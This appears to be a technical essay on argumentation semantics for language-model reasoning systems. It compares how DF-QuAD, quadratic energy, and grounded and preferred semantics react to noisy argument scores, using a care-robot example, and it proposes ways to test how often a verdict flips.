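*Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing semantics can disagree completely even on simple frameworks. Its opening example is a debate about AI and jobs, with a root at 0.5, an attacker at 0.9 and supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. The paper reports final strengths of 0.19 for DF-QuAD, 0.37 for quadratic energy, 0.41 for the Euler-based semantics and 0.62 for a fourth semantics modelled on neural networks, so only the fourth would give a "yes". However, the paper's formula for the fourth semantics yields 0.35, which makes all four verdicts "no".

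A better example in the same paper has two arguments, a root with a base score of 1 and an attacker with a strength of 1. DF-QuAD gives the root a final strength of 0, quadratic energy gives 0.5 and the Euler-based semantics gives 1. An attacker with a strength of 1 reduces its target to 0 under DF-QuAD, while nothing can weaken an argument that starts at 1 under the Euler-based semantics. These scores are extreme, but a language model can easily return 100% for both a claim and an objection to it. The choice of semantics alone then determines whether the system completely rejects or accepts the claim.

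Alfano and colleagues also found a case in which DF-QuAD behaves erratically. Adding a second attacker and a supporter to this framework, both at strength 1, makes the root jump from 0 to 1. The product on each side is now zero, so the net support is zero and the root returns to its base score. Adding more arguments on either side would not change the root's strength.

Semantics that use sums have a different weakness. Under quadratic energy, two attackers of strength 1 with no supporters lower a root from 1 to 0.2. Adding 1,000 attackers and 1,000 supporters, all of strength 1, doesn't change the result, although the two sides are now almost evenly matched.

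Alfano and colleagues therefore propose to scale the net support by its size relative to the total. They multiply the summed net support g by |g| and divide the result by either the larger of the two sides' sums or both sums together. They then apply one of two influence functions, the one from quadratic energy or a new one called the double rectified linear unit. The new function stretches the base score to a scale from −1 to 1, adds the scaled net support, cuts off anything outside the scale and converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1. With the default settings, the final strength is

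w + (scaled net support)/2, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

These semantics satisfy all twelve principles that the paper considers, and they treat a near-tie among many arguments as a near-tie. This corrects some implausible strengths, but the semantics were not designed to deal with noisy scores, and they do not make these verdicts steadier because scaling never changes the sign of the net support. For the care robot, dividing by the larger side gives 0.1 × 0.1/0.7 = 0.014, and the root finishes at 0.507. The robot still tells the daughter in the first run and keeps quiet in the second, and its flip rate is still 24%. In the example with three arguments on each side, the flip rate is 11%, as for every other semantics that compares the two sums from a root at 0.5.

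Accuracy doesn't settle the choice between semantics either. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* trained and tested its four argument scorers with both DF-QuAD and quadratic energy, and neither semantics was consistently more accurate. Mossakowski and Neuhaus doubt that everyone will ever agree on one semantics, because different formulas express different intuitions about how reasons combine.

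For a language-model system, the most important of these intuitions is probably how to count overlapping reasons. Suppose the model writes both "untreated illness endangers him" and "he could become seriously ill without his pills", scores each at 0.4, and scores the request for confidentiality at 0.7. Under the sum rule, the two supporters total 0.8, which exceeds 0.7, so the system tells the daughter. Under DF-QuAD they combine to 0.64, so it keeps quiet. If the two arguments are one reason in different words, that reason should count once, at 0.4, and even 0.64 is too high. Adding the scores would be easier to defend if the reasons were separate. No formula can make this distinction from the scores alone, so a designer should merge duplicate arguments before combining scores.

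## Grounded and preferred semantics: when a small score change switches an attack on or off

Under a gradual semantics, a change in a score usually changes the final strength a little. Plain grounded and preferred semantics use only the arguments and the attacks between them, so rescoring the same arguments doesn't change the result. Noise in the scores can affect the verdict only when a system uses scores to decide which attacks count. Each attack then either succeeds or fails, so most small score changes have no effect, but a few reverse the verdict.

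### Which attacks succeed

Under a common rule, an attack succeeds unless its target scores strictly higher than the attacker. Value-based frameworks apply the same idea to ranked values. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people’s assessment of argument strength* gives a numerical version, in which an argument's strength depends on how far it promotes each value and how important that value is.

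Han and colleagues use a similar rule to check facts against retrieved documents. A model gives each passage a credibility score, and when two passages contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. It had, according to a headline with a score of 0.40. According to the body of the same report, which scored 0.62, the man tore his oesophagus by vomiting. The second passage therefore defeated the first, and would still have done so if each score had moved 0.1 towards the other.

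In their system, the grounded extension only informs a language model, which gives the final answer, so a stable extension doesn't guarantee a stable answer. On one dataset, with ten passages per question, the extension contained every passage for 73% of the questions. Accuracy was 78.2% when the model saw neither the credibility scores nor the list of accepted passages, 76.7% with the list alone and 80.3% with both. The list therefore helped only when the model also saw the scores.

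A threshold can also determine whether an attack exists. *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents that negotiate software requirements. Fixed patterns produce some attacks, such as a critique's attack on the proposal it criticises. A language model suggests further conflicts, and the system admits only those that pass a threshold. A suggested conflict close to the threshold can therefore be admitted in one run and rejected in the next.

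### Computing the extensions

For any set of arguments S, let Γ(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends, counting only the attacks that succeed. The grounded extension is the result of starting with the empty set and applying Γ until nothing changes:

E₀ = ∅, E₁ = Γ(E₀), E₂ = Γ(E₁), …

E₁ contains the arguments that nothing defeats.

In the same notation, a set S is admissible if it is conflict-free and S ⊆ Γ(S). A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.

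Suppose the care robot has three arguments in a chain:

- c, "he is confused, so the request does not bind", scores 0.90 and attacks b.
- b, "he asked for confidentiality", scores 0.85 and attacks a.
- a, "tell her, he is in danger", scores 0.80.

Each attacker scores higher than its target, so both attacks succeed. Nothing defeats c, so E₁ = {c}. The argument c defeats b and so defends a, which gives E₂ = {a, c}. Applying Γ again adds nothing, so {a, c} is the grounded extension and the robot tells the daughter. It is also the only preferred extension.

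In a finite framework, grounded and preferred semantics always agree if the defeats form no cycle. Cheng and colleagues' default procedure produced no cycles, and the two semantics agreed. When they admitted more attacks, cycles appeared and the results diverged.

Under the rule above, cycles of defeats are rare because, except when an argument attacks itself, they require tied scores. If x defeats y, y defeats z and z defeats x, then each argument scores at least as high as the one it defeats, so all three scores must be equal. With finely graded scores, the choice between grounded and preferred semantics will seldom matter. It matters more with verbal labels or heavily rounded scores, which often produce ties.

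### A chain that flips and a single attack that does not

If each score in the chain shifts independently by −0.1, 0 or +0.1, with equal probability, there are 27 equally likely cases. The robot keeps quiet only if c's attack on b fails and b's attack on a succeeds. The attack on b fails in three of the nine combinations of c's and b's scores.

| Score of c | Score of b | Scores of a at which b's attack succeeds | Cases |
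|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.70, 0.80 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 3 |

The grounded verdict therefore flips in 8 of 27 cases, or about 30%.

Under DF-QuAD, the verdict on a never flips if the cut-off is 0.5. Here, DF-QuAD multiplies an argument's score by one minus its attacker's strength. Without noise, c lowers b to 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.085, and b lowers a to 0.80 × 0.915 = 0.732. In the worst case, with scores of 0.70 for a, 0.95 for b and 0.80 for c, the final strength of a is still 0.567.

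A different example gives the opposite result. Suppose a scores 0.70 and its only attacker, "she would only worry", scores 0.30. With the same noise, the attacker never scores above 0.40 and a never scores below 0.60. The attack fails in all nine cases, so under grounded semantics the robot always tells the daughter. DF-QuAD gives a final strength of 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, which is a "no". The final strength rises above 0.5 in three of the nine cases: when a alone rises to 0.80, when the attacker alone falls to 0.20, and when both happen.

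Which semantics is steadier depends on the case. Under grounded semantics, stability depends on the score gaps between attackers and targets in the attacks that affect the verdict. Under DF-QuAD, it depends on how far the final strength is from the cut-off, compared with how far noise can move it. In the chain, both gaps are only 0.05, but the final strength is 0.232 above the cut-off. In the second example, the gap is 0.40, but the final strength is only 0.01 below the cut-off.

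With this rule, the grounded verdict depends only on the order of the scores, so a shift that affects all scores equally doesn't change it. If a new prompt lowers every score in the chain by 0.20, the grounded verdict stays the same, while DF-QuAD's result falls to 0.60 × (1 − 0.65 × 0.30) = 0.483, which is a "no". A ranking of the arguments is therefore enough to compute the grounded verdict, and a designer who gets that ranking from pairwise comparisons doesn't have to convert it into numbers between 0 and 1.

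### Other ways to treat an attack on a stronger target

Part of the chain's instability comes from the rule that turns attacks and preferences into defeats. *On the Existence of an Inverse Solution for Preference-Based Reductions in Argumentation* (Zaninotto, Yun and colleagues, 2026) sets out four such rules. In a mutual attack, all four drop the weaker side's attack, but they differ when a one-way attack targets a stronger argument. The table shows each rule's results on the 27 cases under grounded semantics.

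| One-way attack on a stronger target | Result for a |
|---|---|
| Drop the attack | Rejected in 8 cases |
| Reverse the attack | Rejected in 8 cases |
| Keep the attack | Accepted in all 27 cases |
| Keep the attack and add the reverse one | Undecided in 9 cases |

The first row gives the rule used so far. Its result in the chain is hard to defend because, when c scores slightly lower than b, the robot accepts that the request is not binding but still lets the request stop it from telling the daughter.

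Other formal systems avoid this by treating some attacks differently. One is ASPIC+, a standard system for building arguments from premises and rules. *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks* (Yuste-Ginel, 2026) uses it to study uncertain preferences. In ASPIC+, an attack on whether a reason applies is called an undercut, and it succeeds whatever the preferences are. The argument that the patient is confused is an undercut because it concerns whether his request for confidentiality counts, not whether he made it. If the system treated it as one, the verdict in this example would never flip.

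However, if undercuts always succeed, then even with a model score of 0.05, "The pills he skips are only vitamins" would completely cancel the argument about danger. A designer would probably want a minimum score for undercuts, but noise can push a score across that minimum too. Still, it makes sense to compare scores only when two arguments really compete, as in the next example.

### Two arguments that attack each other

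Suppose "tell her" scores 0.62, "keep quiet" scores 0.60, and each attacks the other. The stronger argument defeats the weaker one, so the robot tells her. With the same noise as before, "keep quiet" becomes the stronger argument in three of nine cases, and the robot then keeps quiet.

A designer can require a larger lead before a target blocks an attack. If the lead must exceed 0.15, both attacks succeed whenever the scores are closer than that, and neither argument wins.

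| Lead needed to block an attack | "Tell her" wins | "Keep quiet" wins | No winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any lead | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| More than 0.15 | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

Requiring the lead reduces how often two independent runs give opposite verdicts from 44% to about 2%, but most runs then have no winner.

When neither side wins, as in the Nixon diamond, grounded semantics leaves both sides undecided. Some systems have a separate status for this. *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (Mailly and Rossit, 2020) describes a setting in which a claim is "blocked" if there are arguments for it but the grounded extension neither contains any of them nor attacks them all. A designer should record blocked claims separately from rejected ones.

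Preferred semantics returns two extensions, {tell her} and {keep quiet}, and the designer has to choose how to get a verdict from them. Sceptical acceptance requires an argument to be in every preferred extension, so it accepts neither argument. Credulous acceptance requires an argument to be in at least one, so it accepts both. This shows that both options are defensible, but the robot can't act on that verdict because it can't both tell the daughter and keep quiet.

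Sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics can include arguments that the grounded extension leaves out. Suppose the two options are "tell the daughter so that she can check on him" and "keep quiet and remind him yourself", and each still defeats the other. Both also attack "nobody needs to do anything", which attacks "record the missed pills", and all these attacks succeed. Each preferred extension then contains one of the two options together with "record the missed pills". Recording the missed pills is therefore sceptically accepted, so the robot can do it whichever option is better. The grounded extension is empty, so it doesn't support recording them.

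Requiring a lead of more than 0.15 to block an attack also affects one-way attacks. In the chain, b never leads c by that much, so c's attack always succeeds and the verdict stops flipping. In other cases, a small score change can still switch an attack on or off, but at a different gap between the scores. For example, without noise, an attack from an argument at 0.52 on one at 0.70 fails under either version of the rule. With noise, it succeeds in one of nine cases when any lead can block it, and in three of nine when the lead must exceed 0.15.

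### Checking every uncertain attack

A designer can also leave uncertain attacks open and check whether they affect which arguments are accepted. An incomplete argumentation framework separates the attacks that certainly hold from those that may or may not. Each way of settling the uncertain attacks gives an ordinary framework, called a completion. An argument is necessarily accepted if it is accepted under the chosen semantics in every completion, and possibly accepted if it is accepted in at least one.

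The verdict on an argument is stable if it is the same in every completion. Mailly and Rossit define stability this way for debates in which new arguments may still appear, but the same test works for attacks that depend on noisy scores. If each score can shift by up to 0.1, an attack is uncertain when the attacker's and target's scores differ by less than 0.2.

Both attacks in the chain are uncertain by this measure, so there are four completions. The grounded extension contains a in all of them except the one where only b's attack succeeds. The argument for telling the daughter is therefore possibly but not necessarily accepted, and the verdict is not stable.

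Now suppose a doctor confirms that the patient is too confused for his request to be binding, and the designer treats c's attack as certain. Two completions remain, and a is in the grounded extension of both. The verdict is now stable, so the designer doesn't need to settle whether b's attack on a succeeds, which is still uncertain.

Xiong and Zhang (2025), in *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments*, study which uncertainties one has to settle to know whether a given set of arguments is an extension. These can differ from the ones that decide whether a single argument is accepted. To make the verdict on a stable, one can either confirm c's attack on b or rule out b's attack on a. But only c's attack affects whether {a, c} is exactly the grounded extension. If c's attack succeeds, the extension is {a, c} regardless of b's attack. If it fails, the extension contains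 b.

Each uncertain attack doubles the number of completions, so ten uncertain attacks give 1,024 and thirty give roughly one billion. A program can quickly check the smaller number but not the larger one.

Some completions may also be impossible. If two arguments attack each other, they can't each be strictly stronger than the other, so at least one attack always succeeds. Yuste-Ginel uses such a case to show that an ordinary incomplete framework can't represent uncertain preferences exactly, because it includes a completion in which both attacks fail. In the robot's case, that completion would accept both "tell her" and "keep quiet". Including impossible completions is safe, since a verdict that holds in all completions also holds in the possible ones, but it makes the test too cautious, because a stable verdict may be classed as unstable due to a completion that could never occur. One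 can avoid this by requiring at least one of the two attacks to succeed.

*On Looking for Local Expansion Invariants in Argumentation Semantics* (Bistarelli, Santini and Taticchi, 2018) proposes a simpler measure of robustness: the number of changes to its attacks that a framework can withstand before its acceptable sets change. In the chain, removing c's attack is enough to reverse the verdict. But this count treats all attacks alike, even though an attack with a gap of 0.05 is much more likely to switch than one with a gap of 0.40.

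### The probability of acceptance

The constellation approach gives each possible framework a probability. The probability of accepting an argument is the sum of the probabilities of the frameworks in which it is accepted under the chosen semantics. Unlike a stability test, this distinguishes a verdict that fails in one run in a thousand from one that fails in one run in three.

Popescu and Wallner (2024), in *Advancing Algorithmic Approaches to Probabilistic Argumentation under the Constellation Approach*, describe the usual way to calculate these probabilities. It assumes that each uncertain argument and attack is present or absent independently of the others. If only attacks are uncertain, the probability of a framework is

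(product of p for the attacks that succeed) × (product of 1 − p for the attacks that fail),

where p is the probability that the attack in question succeeds.

In the chain, c scores at least as high as b in six of nine cases, so its attack on b succeeds with probability 2/3. The same is true of b's attack on a. The next table compares the independence formula with the 27 cases.

| Attacks that succeed | Grounded verdict | Cases predicted by independence | Actual cases |
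|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Tell her | 12 | 10 |
| Only c's attack on b | Tell her | 6 | 8 |
| Only b's attack on a | Keep quiet | 6 | 8 |
| Neither | Tell her | 3 | 1 |

The formula gives a 78% probability that the robot tells the daughter, but the true figure is 70%, so the formula underestimates the flip rate as 22% instead of 30%. It wrongly assumes that the two attacks are independent, when both depend on b's score. When that score is high, c's attack is more likely to fail and b's attack is more likely to succeed, and the robot keeps quiet when both happen.

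The error is worse for the mutual attack at 0.62 and 0.60. When any lead can block an attack, the two attacks succeed with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Assuming independence gives a probability of 2/9 that both succeed and 2/9 that neither does. Both outcomes are impossible with these scores and this noise, but the formula gives them a combined probability of 44%.

Popescu and Wallner explain how to include dependencies between arguments by assigning probabilities to combinations of arguments rather than to each argument separately. For score noise, it is usually easier to store the complete set of scores from each of several runs, work out which attacks succeed in each run, and count the verdicts. Each set contains a single score for b, which determines both attacks, so this method includes the dependency automatically.

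Exact calculation is difficult for large frameworks. Popescu and Wallner prove that counting the frameworks that accept an argument is hard even when the attacks form no cycles. Their algorithm handled some frameworks with 750 arguments within five minutes, but it solves an easier problem, calculating the probability that a given set is an extension. Language models in these systems usually produce frameworks small enough for exact calculation.

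*A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation* (Riveret, Baroni and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the constellation approach, which deals with uncertainty about which arguments to include, from the epistemic approach, which deals with uncertainty about whether to accept them. The 70% here means that about 70% of scoring runs would lead the robot to tell the daughter, not that telling her is 70% likely to be right. If the model always overrates arguments about danger, nearly every run could give the same wrong verdict.

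### Abrupt changes and abstention

Thieyre, Beynier and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reassessing the Impact of Reading Behaviour in Online Debates* that extension-based semantics, such as grounded semantics, are unsuitable for online debates because a single new argument can change the status of many others. They studied how well a reader can judge a debate after reading only part of it, using 2,959 debates from Kialo, a platform where users post arguments for and against a claim. An earlier study of this question had used grounded semantics, but they chose gradual semantics instead.

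In a line of arguments where each attacks the one before it and all score 0.5, every attack succeeds. Under grounded semantics, the first argument is accepted when it is alone, rejected when a second is added, accepted again when a third is added, and so on, however long the line gets. Thieyre and colleagues calculated how gradual semantics treat the same line. Under DF-QuAD, the second argument lowers the first argument's strength by 0.25, the third raises it by 0.125, and the sixth changes it by only 0.016.

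There is also some evidence that people accept arguments by degree. According to *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people’s assessment of argument strength*, Rahwan and colleagues found that people accept an argument again after its attacker has been defeated, but less strongly than if nothing had attacked it. DF-QuAD reproduces this in the chain, where argument a has a final strength of 0.732 instead of 0.80, while grounded semantics treats both situations the same.

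The objection is convincing for displaying the state of a debate, because a reader can make use of a strength that moves slightly. It is weaker for a system that must give a verdict, because a yes-or-no answer still has to change at some point, even when a gradual semantics makes the strength smooth. Thieyre and colleagues themselves count an argument as accepted when its final strength exceeds 0.5 in one of their measures. This cut-off brings back the abrupt change, as the example of the argument at 0.70 with one attacker at 0.30 shows.

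Grounded semantics also has the advantage that it can abstain. If two moral considerations are so close that noise decides which one scores higher, "undecided" describes the situation better than a confident "tell her" in one run and a confident "keep quiet" in the next. For it to abstain in such cases, the designer has to require a larger lead before an attack is blocked, because if any lead is enough, the mutual attack at 0.62 and 0.60 always has a winner. Noise can then still change a verdict to "undecided" or back, but this is usually less harmful than reversing it.

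Abstention protects the patient only if it leads to a further step, such as asking him again or calling a nurse. If the robot simply waits, the daughter doesn't learn about the missed medicine, just as if it had decided to keep quiet.

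## Testing a single verdict before relying on it

Most verdicts hardly ever flip and a few flip often, so a model's average noise doesn't show whether a particular verdict is safe to act on. To find out, one has to test the case itself, either by rerunning it many times and counting the flips or by calculating how far the scores would have to move to flip the verdict.

### Measuring the flip rate

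Suppose the care robot has decided to tell the daughter, and there is time to check the decision before it does.

1. Write down the reference verdict, which is the one the robot is about to act on, and the settings that produced it.
2. Store the arguments and have the model score them again at least 20 times, with caching switched off.
3. Compute the verdict from each new set of scores and count how many differ from the reference.
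4. Report the flip rate with a confidence interval.
5. Repeat the test with arguments that the model writes afresh for every run.

The designer should set the reference verdict before the reruns. If they instead use the majority verdict of those runs, the flip rate cannot exceed 50%, and even a verdict that is a coin toss will show an average flip rate of only about 41% over 20 runs. With the issued verdict as the reference, a flip rate of 76% is possible and would show that the robot was about to act on an unusual run.

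If 3 of the 20 runs say "keep quiet", the flip rate is 15%. The Wilson interval shows how uncertain this figure is. For an observed rate p in n runs, its limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here this gives 0.206 ± 0.154, or about 5% to 36%. The simpler textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would run from −1% to 31%, and with no flips at all it would shrink to exactly zero. The Wilson interval for no flips in 20 runs is 0% to 16%, which is a fairer description of what 20 runs can show.

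An interval of 5% to 36% for the flip rate is too wide to distinguish a fairly dependable verdict from one that flips a third of the time. With 30 flips in 200 runs, the interval would narrow to between 11% and 21%.

A designer who only wants to know whether the verdict ever flips can calculate the number of runs in advance. If the true flip rate is f, the chance of seeing at least one flip in n runs is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 95% chance of seeing a flip requires 29 runs if the flip rate is 10%, 59 if it is 5% and 299 if it is 1%. At a flip rate of 10%, a set of 20 runs would show no flips about one time in eight.

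If the model scores each argument in a separate request, any of the 20 scores for the danger argument could have occurred with any of the 20 for confidentiality, so the designer can compute the verdict for all 400 pairs. This usually gives a more precise estimate than the 20 original pairs, though a less precise one than 400 independent runs would, and the Wilson formula no longer applies. The method doesn't work when one prompt scores all the arguments, because their scores may then rise and fall together.

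Step 5 measures the whole system. Suppose the verdict flips in 8 of 20 runs with fresh arguments (40%, interval 22% to 61%). This interval overlaps with the one for rescoring alone, so 20 runs of each kind are too few to show that new arguments add to the instability. A better design generates ten sets of arguments and scores each set ten times. If the verdict varies within a set, the variation comes from the scores, and if it is steady within sets but differs between them, the variation comes from the arguments. The 100 results are not independent, because verdicts from the same set tend to agree.

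### Why one prompt is not enough

Rerunning one prompt can't show how much the verdict depends on that prompt, because the prompt is the same in every run. Suppose that with one scoring prompt the danger argument leads by 0.15 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The verdict will flip about once in 700 runs. With an equally reasonable prompt, the danger argument might trail by 0.10, and the robot would keep quiet in 98% of runs. Running the first prompt a thousand times would measure its flip rate precisely but wouldn't reveal that the second prompt usually reverses the verdict.

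When testing whether rewording the prompt changes the verdict, the sample size is the number of prompts. If the designer tries five rewordings and none changes the majority verdict, the Wilson interval for the share of rewordings that would change it still runs from 0% to 43%. This interval is only a rough guide, because the designer chose the rewordings rather than drawing them at random from all reasonable prompts. Once the designer knows the run noise, it is usually better to use further requests to test many prompts with a few runs each. The same applies when testing across models.

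### How far the scores must move

Kampik and colleagues' strength change explanations can be used to find which score is responsible for a flip, which a flip rate doesn't show. The user chooses which arguments' base scores may change and how the final strengths of certain arguments should be ordered. A strength change explanation is a set of new base scores that produces this order. It is optimal if no other explanation has a smaller total change, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new scores.

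Adding a dummy argument with a fixed score of 0.5 and no attackers or supporters makes a yes-or-no verdict fit this definition. The robot tells the daughter as long as the root is stronger than the dummy. In the original example, danger scores 0.70 and confidentiality scores 0.60. The verdict reverses if danger drops by 0.10, confidentiality rises by 0.10, or both move 0.05 in those directions. All three explanations have an amount of 0.10 and are optimal.

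Suppose danger scores 0.80, confidentiality 0.60 and a third argument, the objection "the pills he skips are only vitamins", 0.15. Under DF-QuAD, the objection lowers the danger argument to 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68. Danger then leads confidentiality by 0.08, so a root with its base score fixed at 0.5 ends at 0.54. The table shows how far each score would have to move to change the verdict if the others stayed fixed, along with invented figures for the noise in repeated scoring.

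| Argument | Score | Verdict flips at | Change needed | Noise (standard deviation) | Change divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 0.80 | 0.706 | 0.094 | 0.04 | 2.4 |
| Confidentiality | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 2.0 |
| Only vitamins | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 |

The optimal explanation raises the confidentiality score by 0.08, but the vitamins score is the most likely to flip the verdict by itself, even though it has to move the furthest. With normally distributed noise, it would do so in about 16% of runs, compared with 2% for confidentiality and 1% for danger. The size of a change doesn't reflect how noisy the score is, so for this purpose one should divide each change by the noise in that score. The verdict can also flip when several scores each move part of the way. If all three vary independently, it flips in about 20% of runs.

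When the framework is a tree, one extra calculation can test a verdict against all joint score changes up to a given size. Freedman and colleagues call an argument "pro" if the path from it to the root contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if it contains an odd number. Under DF-QuAD, raising a pro score never lowers the root's strength, and raising a con score never increases it. One can therefore test a "yes" by lowering every pro score by some amount, raising every con score by the same amount, and recomputing. If the verdict is still "yes", no combination of changes up to that size can reverse it. In the example, the verdict survives changes of 0.03 but not 0.04. Since even the steadiest scores have a standard deviation of 0.04, this test can't show that the verdict is safe.

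The shortcut can fail when an argument reaches the root by several paths. Kampik and colleagues point out that raising the argument's score by 0.10 may then strengthen the root, while raising the score slightly more may weaken the root. They use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the scores in the direction that most reduces errors in the order. They tested it under DF-QuAD on 400 artificial layered graphs, 100 of each of four shapes, with 59 to 104 arguments per graph.

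When every score could change, the search found an explanation for 99% to 100% of the graphs. When only the scores in the middle layers could change, it succeeded for 24% to 87%, depending on the graphs' shape, and when only those in the first layer could change, it almost always failed. A failed search doesn't prove that the verdict is stable, because the search can stop too early or get stuck. The verdict is fragile if the search finds a change within the measured noise that reverses it. If the search finds only a large change, a smaller one may still exist, because the search minimises errors in the order and not the amount of change.

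Sometimes Kampik and colleagues can prove that no explanation exists. Suppose the robot must choose whether to call the daughter now or tonight, and both options have exactly the same attackers and supporters. If the options' own base scores are fixed, no change to the arguments can reverse the order of the options under DF-QuAD, quadratic energy or the Euler-based semantics. Noise in the arguments' scores, however large, therefore cannot reverse this choice.

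### Correctable and fragile

In Freedman and colleagues' example, a user reversed the label by lowering a fallacious attacker's score from 0.9 to 0.5. This correction is also a strength change explanation, but a smaller change might have been enough. If the root started at 0.5 with one argument on each side, the supporter must have scored above 0.5 and no higher than 0.9. If the supporter scored 0.85, the attacker's score only had to fall by slightly more than 0.05, which ordinary noise could easily cause, whereas a supporter at 0.55 would have required a fall of more than 0.35.

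If a small change in a score can flip a verdict, the verdict is therefore easy to correct but also easy to upset by chance. Making the system less sensitive makes the verdict more stable but harder to correct. For example, if the claim had a second attacker with a strength of 1, neither noise in the first attacker's score nor the user's correction would affect the result under DF-QuAD. Quadratic energy satisfies a stricter version of Freedman and colleagues' property, under which a correction changes the final strength, though not necessarily the verdict.

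A verdict can resist noise and still respond to corrections, because corrections are usually much larger than noise. If scores typically vary by 0.05 and users change them by 0.3 or 0.4, a verdict that flips at 0.2 will withstand most of the noise and still change in response to a good objection. The system also has to keep the corrected score, because the original score may come back if the model scores the argument again on the next run.

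### Removing arguments instead of changing scores

Removing whole arguments is another way to test what a decision depends on. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several language-model experts answer a question. Each distinct answer becomes the root of its own tree. The experts write reasons for and against each answer, review each other's reasons and rebut the criticisms. A coordinating model then scores every argument for relevance, evidence and logic, and the average of the three is the argument's base score. The system selects the answer with the highest final strength.

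To test the result, the system cuts the link between one argument and its parent, leaves all base scores unchanged and recomputes the winner. It does this for each argument in turn. Jin and colleagues call a cut "winner-critical" if it changes the winner, and they treat a lack of such cuts as evidence that the decision is robust.

In an illustration by Jin and colleagues, the winning answer starts with a base score of 0.55, and its supporters raise it to 0.71. The runner-up starts at 0.72 and ends at 0.69. They call this victory "fragile" because the lead is only 0.02. Under DF-QuAD, the runner-up would tie if its base score rose by about 0.02. If both answers' base scores varied by 0.03 and nothing else did, the runner-up would overtake the winner in about 28% of runs.

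Removing an argument is a much bigger change than adjusting its score by a realistic amount. Under DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and the Euler-based semantics, removal has the same effect as setting the argument's final strength to zero. The two tests can therefore rank arguments very differently. In the vitamin example, removing the danger argument moves the root from 0.54 to 0.20, removing confidentiality moves it to 0.84, and removing the objection moves it only to 0.60. The objection looks least important by the removal test, although noise in its score is the most likely to flip the verdict.

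A verdict can also survive every removal and still be fragile, because removing arguments doesn't test the root claim's own score. Suppose the model scores the root at 0.55 and its only attacker at 0.05, so the root finishes at 0.52. Removing the attacker can only strengthen the root, so there is no critical removal. But if the model had scored the root at 0.52, the root would have finished at 0.49 and the verdict would have flipped.

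Near-duplicate arguments also hide how much a verdict depends on one reason. If two arguments state the same reason, removing one changes little, even if the verdict rests entirely on that reason. Jin and colleagues noticed this, so they drop a new argument when its text is too similar to the text of its siblings or of arguments one level up.

Their experiments reveal less about brittle decisions than the terms "reversal" and "structural stability" suggest. They count a reversal when the answer that led on base scores differs from the one that won after the argumentation in the same run. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, 20 reversals corrected an error and 11 introduced one. Structural stability is the average lead of the strongest correct answer over the strongest wrong one, for questions where the experts proposed both. With GPT-4o mini and DF-QuAD, it ranged from −0.05 to 0.27 across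 seven benchmarks. This average shows whether the strengths favour correct answers, but an average lead of 0.04 could come from many near ties or from large leads in both directions.

A more useful test is to compare the verdict with a second judge's. The coordinating model read a summary of each debate, without seeing the scores or the trees, and rated the answers directly. It preferred a different answer from the winning one in 136 of 2,454 questions (5.5%). A disagreement doesn't show which answer is right, but checking for one takes a single extra request and could help a designer decide which verdicts to rerun.

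### Which score to recheck

If checking every score is impractical, one needs a way to choose which to check. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (Al Anaissy, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) compares two measures of how much one argument affects another. One is based on removal, and the other uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. The Shapley measure averages the effect of removing an attack over every possible order of removing all the attacks on the same target. For an argument that doesn't attack the target directly, it multiplies the values along each path to the target, with a sign that depends on whether the argument attacks or defends the target.

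An attacker's removal effect can differ from its Shapley value. For example, in one of the semantics studied, an argument's strength is 1 divided by (1 + the sum of its attackers' strengths). With two attackers of strength 1, the target has a strength of 1/3. Removing one attacker raises it to 1/2, and removing both raises it to 1. Each attacker's removal effect is therefore 1/6, so the two effects add up to only half of the total loss of 2/3. The Shapley value averages the effect of removing an attacker first (1/6) and removing it second (1/2), which gives each attacker 1/3 and accounts for the whole loss.

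The Shapley value is therefore better than single removals at finding important reasons that overlap, and a person should read those reasons carefully. It is less suitable for deciding which score to measure again. Al Anaissy and colleagues define both measures for frameworks that have only attacks and no base scores, and both measures describe an argument's whole contribution, not the effect of a small change in its score. The root's sensitivity to a score, multiplied by the noise in that score, is a better guide to what to recheck. In the vitamins example, this product is 0.017 for danger, 0.020 for confidentiality and 0.040 for the objection. The designer should therefore check the objection first, ideally by finding out what the pills are.

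### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published study of how often a complete argumentation system changes its verdict when run again. Zhou and colleagues ran each configuration once. Freedman and colleagues leave the effect of temperature to future work.

Jin and colleagues set the temperature to zero, but their baselines suggest that this didn't make the answers repeatable. When they asked GPT-4o mini directly, it got 79.2% of TruthfulQA questions right in a single pass and 75.8% by majority vote over three passes. Identical passes would have given the same accuracy, so at least 17 of the 500 answers must have changed. A full run of their system makes many more requests per question, each of which could vary.

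The missing experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could take 200 questions, half factual and half moral, generate ten sets of arguments for each, and score every set ten times. With one supporter, one attacker and a fixed root, this takes 4,000 requests to write the arguments and 40,000 to score them. They could then use the same scores to compute verdicts under several semantics. Repeating the scoring with reworded prompts and other models would show how much prompt wording and model choice add to the variation in verdicts. The results should include the flip rate for each question as well as the average, because a few close cases probably account for most of the flips.

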